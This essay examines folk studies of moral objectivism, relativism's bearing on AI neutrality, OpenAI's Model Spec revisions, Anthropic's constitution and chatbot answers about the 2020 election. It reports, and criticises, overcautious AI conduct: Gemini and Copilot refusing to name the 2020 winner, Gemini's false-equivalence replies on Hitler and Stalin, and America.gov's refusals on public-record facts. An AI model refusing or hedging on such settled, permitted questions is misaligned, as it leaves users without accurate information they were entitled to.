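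These averages combine very different results for different moral questions. In the second experiment, 83% of participants thought there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, but only 22% thought so about abortion and 17% about assisted dying. The experimenters didn't ask about eating meat. It seems closer to abortion than to bank robbery, because people openly disagree about it, so the figure of 70% may be a poor guide to how people would see Anna and Tom's disagreement.

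Whether people judge a moral disagreement to be faultless may also depend on who is disagreeing. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues compare moral claims with "January is a winter month". Two people in New York who disagree about that can't both be right, but a New Yorker and an Australian can. In the first of six studies, 223 students in New York considered two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, one of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible.

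That second person was either another student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an alien whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. Average agreement was 5.4 for the student, 4.4 for the warrior and 3.2 for the alien. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern, and so did a group who considered all three judges side by side. Changing the nationality of the killer, instead of the judge, had no overall effect.

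The participants weren't relativists about everything. When a classmate and a warrior disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in a helicopter, or about where pasta comes from, participants mostly thought that one of them had to be wrong. In a further study, participants were less willing in moral cases than in factual ones to say that one of the judges must have a false belief, but more willing to say that one must lack a good reason. So when they said that neither judge had to be wrong about a moral question, they didn't seem to mean only that both were reasonable.

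The Pentars may have distorted the results, however, because people might hesitate to call an alien wrong if they doubt that it understands what being stabbed is like. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied how well the alien could understand the harm, among other changes, and again found high rates of objectivism.

### Disagreeing when nobody has to be wrong

Many philosophers have assumed that if two people disagree about morals, at least one of their claims must be false. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether ordinary speakers make this assumption. They reused the story of Dylan's knife, with Sam saying that Dylan did nothing wrong and Jim saying that he did something wrong. In the experiment summarised below, 521 people each rated one of two statements from 1 to 7.

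| Who says that Dylan did nothing wrong | "At least one must be incorrect" | "They disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An alien | 4.2 | 5.8 |

When the speakers came from more distant cultures, people were less sure that one of them was wrong, but about as likely to think the speakers disagreed. In an earlier experiment, 248 people judged whether Jim could properly reply "No", and the results showed a similar gap. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the gap appeared again in the case of Dylan's knife but not in the case of Napoleon's helicopter.

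Khoo and Knobe suggest that people disagree when they try to change a conversation in incompatible ways. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", neither has said anything false. Jim and the alien might likewise be proposing incompatible ways of treating Dylan's act, even if both their claims are true. This helps contextualists, since Hare's missionary and cannibals could disagree in the same way. But the gap between judging that two speakers disagree and judging that one of them is wrong is widest for aliens. When speakers share a culture, as Anna and Tom do, people tend to think that one of them is wrong.

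The experiments also concern what people mean by "wrong", and don't show who is right. Khoo and Knobe imagine two speakers in different places, one of whom says that the speed of light is 186,000 miles per second "here" while the other says that it isn't. They then imagine asking people whether the two must contradict each other. Someone who knew no physics might think that both could be right. That answer would be good evidence of what "here" means, but very poor evidence that the speed of light varies from place to place.

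### Do the experiments measure what people think?

*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review by Pölzler and Wright (2019), gives several reasons to doubt that Goodwin and Darley's participants were objectivists. A cultural relativist thinks that an act is wrong if most people in a culture think so. If two Princeton students disagree about whether an act is wrong, the relativist should say that one of them must be mistaken, because both belong to the same culture. Goodwin and Darley would have counted that answer as objectivist. Participants may also call a claim "true" simply because they agree with it, and may have no view about whether morality depends on what people think.

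Pölzler and Wright tried to do better in their own study, *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019). Participants first learned the difference between making a moral claim and making a claim about morality. They then read about two people who disagree, and chose one of four answers: one person is right, both are right, both are wrong, or neither is right or wrong. Those who chose the first answer got further questions, such as whether one person would still be wrong if the two came from different cultures. Participants counted as realists only if they kept saying yes or thought moral truth depends on God's commands.

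After the researchers excluded careless answers, 117 people remained. They gave anti-realist answers 77% of the time when asked about morality in general, and nearly 90% of the time when asked about particular issues. Most of these answers made moral truth depend on a culture or an individual.

Pölzler and Wright admit that offering more anti-realist options than realist ones may have raised these figures. Some of the detailed results are also hard to believe. Only 2% of answers about racial discrimination counted as realist, compared with 14% about abortion. Goodwin and Darley had found the opposite order, with 79% saying there could be a correct answer about discrimination and 22% about abortion. This may be because Pölzler and Wright gave people a statement that discrimination was *not* wrong, which could have confused them.

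Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, go further and argue that most participants don't understand such questions in the way researchers intend. Together, the studies give good evidence that people treat some moral questions as more settled than others, but much weaker evidence that people hold any particular theory of moral truth. So a developer can't justify a model's neutrality by saying that the public is relativist.

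### Why relativism doesn't support neutrality

Suppose that relativism is true anyway. People often conclude that nobody should take sides in moral disputes, but this doesn't follow.

According to assessment relativism, anyone who asks whether eating meat is wrong has to answer by their own standard, so each person can have good grounds for taking a side. Eating meat is wrong by Anna's standard but not by Tom's, so each is mistaken by the other's standard. If a friend tells them that neither of them is right, his remark is false by both standards.

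A contextualist allows that Anna and Tom may both speak truly, but only in the sense that eating meat is wrong by Anna's standard and permissible by Tom's. Anna can accept this and still object to what Tom does. Similarly, learning that burglary is permissible by a burglar's standard would not weaken her reasons to guard against it.

"We ought to be tolerant" is also a moral claim. Bernard Williams criticised relativists who say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and then conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. Their conclusion uses "wrong" in the unrestricted sense that their premise rules out. If all moral claims are relative to a standard, so is the claim about tolerance, and some standards, such as those of a crusading religion, require intolerance. Accepting relativism would not give a member of such a religion a reason to stop crusading.

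The moral philosopher David Wong has a better argument for tolerance. He adds to relativism the principle that we shouldn't interfere with other people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, we may be unable to persuade some people even then, so we have a reason to leave them alone. But the argument depends mostly on the principle about justification, which is a moral principle that a realist could accept too.

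The possibility of being wrong may even give realists a reason for tolerance that relativists lack. If Anna thinks there is a fact about eating meat that doesn't depend on her, she should take seriously that Tom may have noticed something she hasn't. A relativist who is sure of her own standard has less to learn from someone whose standard differs.

Belief in relativism might still make people more tolerant. In several studies covered by Pölzler and Wright's review, people who regarded a moral issue as objective tended to be less tolerant of those who disagreed about it, and less comfortable with them. Other experiments found that encouraging people to think of morality as objective made them less likely to cheat and more likely to give to charity. These findings are about the effects of believing a theory, and they don't show that the theory gives anyone a reason to be neutral.

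### A speaker with no moral standard

Someone might accept all this about Anna and Tom but object that an AI model, unlike them, has no moral standard of its own. If it has none, assessment relativism implies that "Eating meat is wrong" is neither true nor false as the model assesses it, just like "Liquorice is tasty". The model could then only describe other people's standards.

But morality doesn't depend on first-hand experience as taste does. Anna can judge that eating chicken is wrong without ever having eaten it, and a model can know everything relevant that she knows about farms. The model also can't easily avoid relying on some standard. If Tom asks for a week of dinner menus, it has to decide whether to include chicken. If he asks for a summary of the debate, it will probably include the view that an animal's pain matters less than a person's, and leave out the view that pain matters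 only in animals with red fur. In making these choices, the model ranks moral considerations, whether or not it has feelings about them.

A model that had no standard of its own could use someone else's, but somebody would have to choose whose. If it uses the user's, it will tell Anna that eating meat is wrong and Tom that it isn't, and each will think it agrees with them. If it uses the majority's, it will call right whatever most people approve of, including slavery in societies that practised it. If it uses its developer's, the developer has taken a side and should say so.

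The model can avoid some of these problems by making the standard explicit. Anna and Tom could both check the claim "If you think that an animal's pain matters nearly as much as a person's, it is hard to justify eating this chicken." A claim like this helps people work out what their values imply, but not whether to change those values, which may be what Tom wanted to know.

### Holding back because people reasonably disagree

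A better reason for a model to hold back comes from political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains public reason as the view that a government may coerce its citizens only if it can justify doing so to them by principles that all of them could reasonably accept. John Rawls developed the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that free people would always disagree about religion and morals, even if they all reasoned well, because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague and people have lived different lives. He concluded that when they settle the basic terms of their life together, they should offer reasons that don't depend on a religion or philosophy that others reasonably reject.

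Rawls left open whether any religion or philosophy is true. A Catholic can believe her faith is true and still think the state shouldn't impose it. In the same way, a developer can think there is a correct answer about eating meat and still not want its model to press that answer on everyone. Anna, Tom and a great many of their fellow citizens use the same model, so it could shift public opinion more than any newspaper columnist could, and most of its users didn't choose it for its moral views.

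This extends Rawls's theory well beyond what he intended. His restrictions apply when people exercise political power over fundamental matters, not to what they say in universities, churches or private conversations. A model's answer doesn't force Tom to do anything. Rawls also thought that citizens could vote on most questions about animals and nature according to their own moral convictions. So the argument for reticence has to rest on the model's unusual influence, and Rawls provides only an analogy.

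Michael Sandel's objection to Rawls applies here. In 1858 Stephen Douglas argued that the American government should take no position on whether slavery was wrong and should let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only to someone who didn't think slavery was wrong. Rawls can answer that public reason condemned slavery because it denied some people their standing as free and equal citizens. He can't give the same answer about eating meat, because chickens aren't citizens and public reason doesn't require anyone to justify anything to them. So if Anna is right, a reticent model respects Tom but neglects the interests of the animals he eats.

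That drawback is a good reason to limit what a model holds back. It can decline to give a verdict on eating meat and still say plainly how farms treat chickens, which arguments are weak and what Tom's own principles seem to imply. It should also be honest about why it is declining. It can say that thoughtful people disagree, which is true on every view of morality. Calling the question "just a matter of opinion" would be a claim about the nature of morality, and the realists who made up most of Bourget and Chalmers's respondents would reject it.

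### Genocide

Suppose Tom is arguing with someone who says genocide isn't wrong. A realist can say that this person is mistaken in the same sense as a flat-Earther is. A constructivist can say so too, as long as rational and well-informed people would all condemn genocide.

The contextualist has more difficulty, because the claim may be true relative to the speaker's framework. Harman accepted something close to this. He thought it odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the murder of the Jews, because Hitler was so far outside our moral agreement that the agreement gave him no reason to refrain. Harman added that we can still call Hitler evil and say that the murders should never have happened. Many people will feel that this leaves out the most important point, that Hitler shouldn't have ordered them.

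Under assessment relativism, Tom can call the other person's claim false, because by Tom's standard genocide is wrong whoever commits it. Tom needn't add that the claim is "true for them" as though that were a defence. The theory does imply that the dispute is faultless, but only in the technical sense that the other person broke no norm of assertion, because he used the word "wrong" sincerely and in line with a terrible standard. An expressivist can also condemn him, and can condemn genocide even in an imaginary world where everybody approves of it.

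Only error theorists have to deny that genocide is wrong, though they can still hate it and try to prevent it. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject error theory, since they are more certain that genocide is wrong than of any premise in Mackie's argument.

Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), found that people who reject universal moral truths in experiments still regard highly unusual moral positions as mistaken, so they don't seem to think every moral view is acceptable. Rawls's idea of public reason doesn't protect a defender of genocide either, because it requires respect only for reasonable views, and the view that some citizens may exterminate others denies that citizens are equals.

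Relativism, expressivism and error theory apply to all moral claims, so if any of them were a good reason for a model to be neutral about eating meat, it would be an equally good reason to be neutral about genocide. Reasonable disagreement does distinguish the two cases, because informed and fair-minded people still disagree about eating meat but not about genocide. If they ever come to agree about meat, a model that was neutral because of their disagreement would have to stop being neutral.

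## "The Earth is flat": how AI developers' rules sort questions

On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. One of the default rules was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrated it with a user who asks whether the model knows that the Earth is flat. In the reply OpenAI wanted, the model says that some people believe this but that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user wants to know. When the user insists that the Earth is flat, the model answers, "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!"

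That would be a good answer if Tom had said he doesn't like liquorice, because the model would have nothing to correct. But if he says the Earth is flat, he is wrong, and the model has the information to correct him.

Under the rule, models should inform people, not influence them, and make users feel that their opinions were respected. OpenAI wrote that if this conflicted with accuracy, the model should still present the facts but acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want. It asked for feedback on this rule in particular, because it was unsure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation and how to determine what is factual. The public had two weeks to reply.

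OpenAI also gave an example of a bad answer, in which the model apologises, refuses to agree and calls the flat Earth a misconception that goes against well-established evidence. This is the only one of the three answers in which the model tells the user he is wrong, though it sounds stiff and some users would find it preachy. When the model reports that scientists agree the Earth is round, it describes what they think, which would be a true description even if they were all mistaken. A model could likewise report that most food critics like liquorice.

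The draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* describes what the company wanted, not what ChatGPT did. According to its full text, OpenAI meant it as guidance for researchers and people who create training data, and had not yet used it in that form.

### The right to believe something false

"Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" usually means that nobody should force people to change what they think. Tom has this right whether his belief is about the Earth or about liquorice. The right would protect him very little if it covered only true beliefs, since anyone who wanted to silence him could just declare him wrong. So we can't tell whether Tom is mistaken from the fact that he has a right to his belief.

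The sentence might also mean that Tom has good reasons for his belief. But he probably doesn't, since he is an adult who has just heard otherwise and can easily look it up.

The model's reply is literally true, so the problem is what it implies. Suppose Tom tells his bank that he has £500 in his account, and the bank's records correctly show £50. If the clerk replied that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, that would be true, but Tom would reasonably conclude that the bank wasn't disputing his figure. People usually say this when they think a question has no correct answer, or when they want to end a conversation politely. A user can't easily tell which way to take the model's reply.

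OpenAI's rule also didn't distinguish contradicting someone from trying to persuade them. A model that answers "No, it's round" has contradicted Tom but left him free to ignore it. It hasn't pressured him, played on his emotions or kept arguing after he lost interest.

OpenAI compared the model to a talented, honest employee, with the user as the manager. The employee suggests a correction when the manager goes wrong, but respects her final decision. This works well for choices that are up to the manager, such as which project to pursue, but the shape of the Earth isn't one of them. On the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, Santiago and Sydney are more than twice as far apart as they really are. An employee who had to schedule flights between them would need to tell the manager that this distance is wrong, even if she had said she didn't want to hear it.

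### How the first draft sorted questions

The draft contains several other disputed questions, and the answers OpenAI wanted were quite different:

| Question | What the model should answer | What this seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer the current or the former president? | It has no political beliefs, but will discuss both presidents' policies | The user should decide |
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | It has no opinion, but some people argue for it and others against | Both sides deserve a hearing |
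| Is genocide ever justified? | No, never | There is a correct answer, and the model should give it |
| Is the Earth flat? | Scientists agree that it is round, but the user can believe what he likes | There is a correct answer, but the model shouldn't insist on it |

The model is firmer about genocide than about the shape of the Earth. If OpenAI had sorted the questions by whether they have a correct answer, it would hardly have treated a moral claim as more certain than a fact astronauts can see. OpenAI seems to have considered the consequences of hedging instead. Hedging about genocide could encourage hatred and would disgust most users, whereas hedging about the Earth's shape does little harm. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it doesn't show which disagreements are faultless.

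The draft also specified that the model has no personal opinions but should show values in line with OpenAI's charter. Presumably, then, OpenAI didn't regard "Genocide is never justified" as an opinion. The draft's suggested answer adds that genocide is "universally condemned", which is a weak reason, because genocide would be just as wrong if one person defended it.

Other parts of the draft fit badly with the reply to the flat-Earther. Under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI told models to explain how much support each view has and not to overemphasise opinions that lack it. It expected this to be its most contentious principle, because people disagree about what is objective. It also ranked possible answers to factual questions, from best to worst:

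1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

"Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" gives no answer, although the model could have given a confident right one.

OpenAI sometimes wanted the model to state unwelcome facts. In another example under the same rule, somebody who uses fentanyl twice a week asks whether that is bad. The model explains that the drug can kill even in small amounts, and suggests a doctor or a support group. It doesn't scold the user, but it treats the danger of fentanyl as a fact rather than a matter of taste.

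### Criticism and the defence from autonomy

The rule soon attracted criticism. In the discussion around *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), a commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one objection was that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". A commenter called it a cheap hack to tell people to believe what they want.

The objection about information seems right. A model can't inform Tom about the Earth without giving him a reason to change his mind, and if he does change it, the model has influenced him. OpenAI partly accepted this when it noted in the draft that information alone may influence a user. The rule could sensibly forbid influencing people by other means, such as flattery or leaving out inconvenient facts.

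The reply still has some merit. The model had already told the user what scientists think, and he hadn't asked for the evidence. Arguing further might only have annoyed him. A developer also has reason to be nervous about a model that tries to change minds whenever the developer is sure of something. The developer will sometimes be wrong on harder questions than the shape of the Earth, and its mistakes would spread widely because so many people use the model.

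These are good reasons not to nag, but they don't explain why the model should stop saying that the Earth is round. If the developer worries about being wrong, the model can express more doubt where there is more doubt, but here there is practically none. It could answer, "It really is round, and I can show you some ways to check, but I won't go on about it." That leaves Tom as free as OpenAI's version does, and also tells him the model's position.

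### "Seek the truth together"

OpenAI (2025) replaced the rule in its version of 12 February. A new section called "Seek the truth together" told models not to have an agenda of their own, and not to steer users by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts, emphasising facts selectively or refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI still appealed to autonomy, and described forming opinions as a core part of it, but models now had to respect users' autonomy by giving them what they needed to form an opinion.

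OpenAI also sorted questions explicitly for the first time, and made the flat Earth its example of a factual question:

- For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, models should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- For personal preferences, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, they should chat casually and respect people's tastes.
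- For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- For fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, they should clearly state that these are wrong.

This is much better than the first draft because it puts questions about anchovies and the shape of the Earth in different categories. OpenAI added that where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, models should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model should say yes rather than call it a complex question with many perspectives.

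But the category with euthanasia and the category with genocide both contain moral questions, so their subject can't separate them. A general theory of moral truth can't either, as with meat and genocide. OpenAI relies on whether an opposing view is "valid", but doesn't explain how to tell. Anna might say that no valid argument supports factory farming. To reject her claim, OpenAI would need something like the test of whether informed and fair-minded people still disagree.

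OpenAI justified holding back on moral questions by saying that an AI assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It conceded that models might therefore stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong. Like the argument from public reason, this justification leaves open whether moral questions have correct answers.

The advice about balance is more ambiguous. OpenAI told models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a view can be widely accepted with little evidence, or the reverse. If half the people in a country came to believe that the Earth is flat, the evidence would not change, and giving their view half the answer would be false balance. But on whether liquorice tastes good, people's opinions may be all there is to report. The formula is much harder to apply to a disputed election than to the shape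 of the Earth, because many people may hold a view that the evidence rules out.

OpenAI also changed its mind about one reply. In a new example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI listed "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation. Nine months earlier, it had wanted models to give a flat-Earther almost exactly that answer. OpenAI objected because the user had asked for an argument, and models should generally do what users ask. The objection didn't depend on taxes being good or on the question having a correct answer. So whether a model may persuade depends on the request, and it may argue for either side of a question with no agreed answer.

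OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the changes and described their aim as intellectual freedom, meaning that people should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. The changes made it a fault to refuse to discuss a polarising topic, on the grounds that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. Discussing euthanasia without taking a stance does less to endorse the status quo than refusing to discuss it, because a user who has heard the best arguments on both sides is better placed to challenge the existing law. A critic could still say that it endorses the status quo to some degree, since that law stays in force. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* disagreed with OpenAI in many places but praised the Model Spec's "refreshing honesty and clarity".

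### The version of October 2025

On 27 October OpenAI (2025) published a version that kept the same four categories and added a sentence about claims without evidence. Models may explain that a theory has no factual support, but they shouldn't condemn it wholesale "or try to persuade the user". This kept part of the 2024 rule. Models no longer had to retreat when a user insisted, but they were still supposed to avoid persuasion unless asked.

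If a model followed this advice too literally, it would understate the case against a flat Earth. "There is no evidence that the Earth is flat" is true, but there is also no evidence that the number of stars in our galaxy is even, and nobody should conclude from that that the number is odd. Tom needs to hear that there is overwhelming evidence that the Earth is round.

The rule against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them) gives better guidance. On objective questions, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user offers an opinion, the model can sympathise with why they hold it but shouldn't change its stance simply to agree. So a model that tells Tom the Earth is round when he asks politely should still tell him so when he insists that it is flat.

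In OpenAI's example of the two presidents, the model should still answer that it has no personal political beliefs and is happy to discuss both presidents. OpenAI rejected "I like whichever president you like!" as neither objective nor helpful.

One instruction does mix up different kinds of question. Under it, a model asked for its "take or opinion" should present its answer as inherently subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. That is right for a take on a haiku. But people also ask for a take on whether a missing friend is likely to be in Boston, or whether a mathematical conjecture is true. The answers to those questions don't depend on anyone's preferences, so the model should say how confident it is. If it called its view subjective, a user might think the question had no correct answer.

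All these rules are defaults that a user or an app developer can change. For example, a developer can instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the app's users may not know this. In the October version, OpenAI added a limit for its own ChatGPT, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that would stop users forming informed opinions.

### The version of October 2026

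OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for not "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but that reason concerns which instructions its models should obey. A model could follow a user's instructions without first deciding whether the user is a good person, and still have a view about euthanasia. So the reason OpenAI gave in 2025, that a model should assist people and not shape them, remains more relevant to what models say about moral questions.

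The version of 29 October 2026 made larger structural changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the rules now follow from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty includes truthfulness about what the model knows and is unsure of, and that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

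Objectivity remains the default. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would prefer. So if the model has a record that Anna is a vegetarian, it can use that to suggest a dinner, but not to decide what to tell her about the ethics of eating meat.

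The new text also covers autonomy in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants, or what future society should choose. OpenAI says such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A model should instead bring up information and consequences that the person may have overlooked, and leave the decision to them. In OpenAI's example, the model can suggest that somebody reconsider sending an angry email they might later regret.

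This is a better account of autonomy than OpenAI gave in 2024, because it concerns what people want and choose. Tom has special authority over whether to send his email but not over whether the Earth is flat, so a model that corrects him about the Earth's shape isn't substituting its judgement for his in the way OpenAI fears. And a model that keeps quiet about a relevant fact makes it harder for him to decide well.

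Mowshowitz thinks the new version is much like the old one in both philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The older examples have the same problem, since hardly anyone who works on AI models is unsure about anchovy ice cream, genocide or the flat Earth. The categories look clear partly because OpenAI illustrated each with a question that plainly belongs there, but most users also ask questions that are harder to place.

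The Model Spec also remains a statement of intentions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action. On disputed questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with very different moral and political views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on these questions, avoid loaded words, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a view it rejects, in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

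Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Its example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the roundness of the Earth in Anthropic's other example, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic adds that reticence doesn't excuse false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths.

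OpenAI and Anthropic both use the shape of the Earth as an example of a settled question, and both want their models to hold back on the most divisive moral questions. But OpenAI sorts questions largely by topic, with an exception for grave violations of human rights, while Anthropic sorts them by why people disagree. Anthropic's test needs no exception for genocide, because reasonable and informed people don't disagree about whether it is wrong.

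The two approaches could also give different results for some factual questions. Suppose Anna asks whether fish feel pain, and experts are divided because the evidence is ambiguous. Under OpenAI's rule for factual questions, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic's test would allow Claude to keep its view to itself. OpenAI's approach seems better here, provided the model also explains how uncertain the answer is. Either fish feel pain or they don't, and an estimate of how likely it is that they do would help Anna decide what to eat. Differences in values are a better reason for reticence than ambiguous evidence, because a model can express doubt about evidence by saying how strong it is.

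The companies also differ over what a model should say about its own views. In OpenAI's examples, the model says that it has no opinion on affirmative action, or no political beliefs. Anthropic allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view but decline to share it. Anthropic's approach is safer because a model's neutral prose is poor evidence that it has no leaning, as the tests in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* showed. It also makes clear that the model is choosing not to take a side. A user who is told that the model has no opinion may suspect that there is nothing to have an opinion about.

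Anthropic is unusually explicit about what it means by moral words. It uses "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, whatever the correct theory of ethics turns out to be, and accepts that ethics may depend on people's attitudes or culture, or may even be confused. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual ones. This discourages Claude from telling Anna and Tom that eating meat is just a matter of opinion, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to moral realism.

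Both companies have to decide who is reasonable. A flat-Earther may think he is the informed one and scientists are hiding the truth. A developer can point him to evidence anybody can check, such as ships disappearing hull first over the horizon, but it has no comparable way to answer someone who says every reasonable person agrees with them about abortion. Anthropic's test therefore works best where the evidence is clear but needs the most judgement on the moral questions for which reticence matters most.

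## "Who won the 2020 election?": settled facts treated as controversies

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in the 2020 American presidential election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Trump blames fraud for his defeat, but courts repeatedly rejected his challenges, and audits and recounts found no significant fraud. If Anna says that Biden won and Tom says that Trump did, they may argue as bitterly as people do about abortion, but Tom is mistaken.

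Tom might reply that Biden took office without really winning. Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. Without "won", Anna and Tom can agree that Congress counted 306 electoral votes for Biden and still disagree about whether fraud produced them. That is also a question of fact, which the audits settled. They may also disagree about whether states should have made postal voting easier that year, which depends partly on how they weigh convenience against security. A model could reasonably take no side on postal voting and still say that Biden won and that fraud didn't change the result.

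### Refusals in 2024

In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit the election questions its AI products answered before the 2024 presidential election. Its chatbot, Gemini, then also declined questions about the 2020 election. Digital Watch's *AI tools struggle with election questions, raising voter confusion concerns* summarises a Washington Post test of several assistants. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot wouldn't say who had won in 2020 and sent users to search engines. Amazon's Alexa often failed to name Biden. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Apple's Siri answered correctly, so AI assistants were able to answer the question at the time.

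In one version of its refusal, Gemini told users it could make mistakes and they could try Google Search. It gave much the same reply to someone who asked whether the election had been stolen from Trump. Google's restriction also covered much more than election results. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, Gemini refused questions about the attack, and a Google spokesperson said it was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

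Some of Gemini's other replies that year embarrassed Google. The pollster Nate Silver posted its response to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* quotes the reply that it was "not possible to say who definitively impacted society more". Elon Musk shared a similar reply to a question about whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Gemini found it "difficult to say definitively which ideology has done more harm", according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). The reply treated Stalin as an ideology, which suggests that Gemini was using a stock response to political comparisons. It later answered instead that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

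Google defended the election refusals but not these replies. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff about Gemini's "problematic text and image responses", which included pictures of Black Vikings. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) prints the memo, in which Pichai admitted that some responses had shown bias and wrote that "we got it wrong". Semafor's reporter blamed the guardrails Google had added, not the underlying model. A letter to Google from Senator Lummis's office cited the Hitler reply as a refusal "to acknowledge widely accepted truths".

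Gemini had no reason to treat the comparison between Musk's posts and Hitler's crimes as an open question. The comparison does involve values, because people can weigh kinds of harm differently. But those differences don't affect the answer, since nobody could seriously defend the view that jokes on the internet are worse than the murder of millions.

### America.gov and Google's AI Mode in 2026

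Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that by October 2026 the Gemini app named Biden when asked who won the 2020 election. Two other services built on AI models were less consistent.

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched a chatbot at America.gov to help people find official information and government services. It runs on Gemini and Musk's Grok. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked it about several of Trump's claims. It answered that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome", and it attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to reply that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave that reply when asked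 about the 2020 election, and when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record.

The answers kept changing the next day. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot at about 9.15 in the morning who won. It replied that it dealt only with government services and official information, and not with "political commentary, including election results". It also declined to say where Barack Obama was born. A colleague in Arkansas got the correct result, with the electoral votes. Rephrasing a question sometimes changed the response, and by that afternoon Lotz was getting direct answers again. Bode (2026), in *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, reports that the chatbot still named Biden a month later.

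The chatbot gave a poor reason for refusing, because election results are official information, published by the Federal Election Commission. It also kept correcting other political claims. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) compares its answers on the first two days. On the second day it refused a question about fraud in 2020, but it still used official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Federal records could answer both of these politically charged questions.

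Nobody outside the government knows why the answers changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a factual question may fall on the edge of what a model treats as too political, so chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could explain the pattern but thought the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

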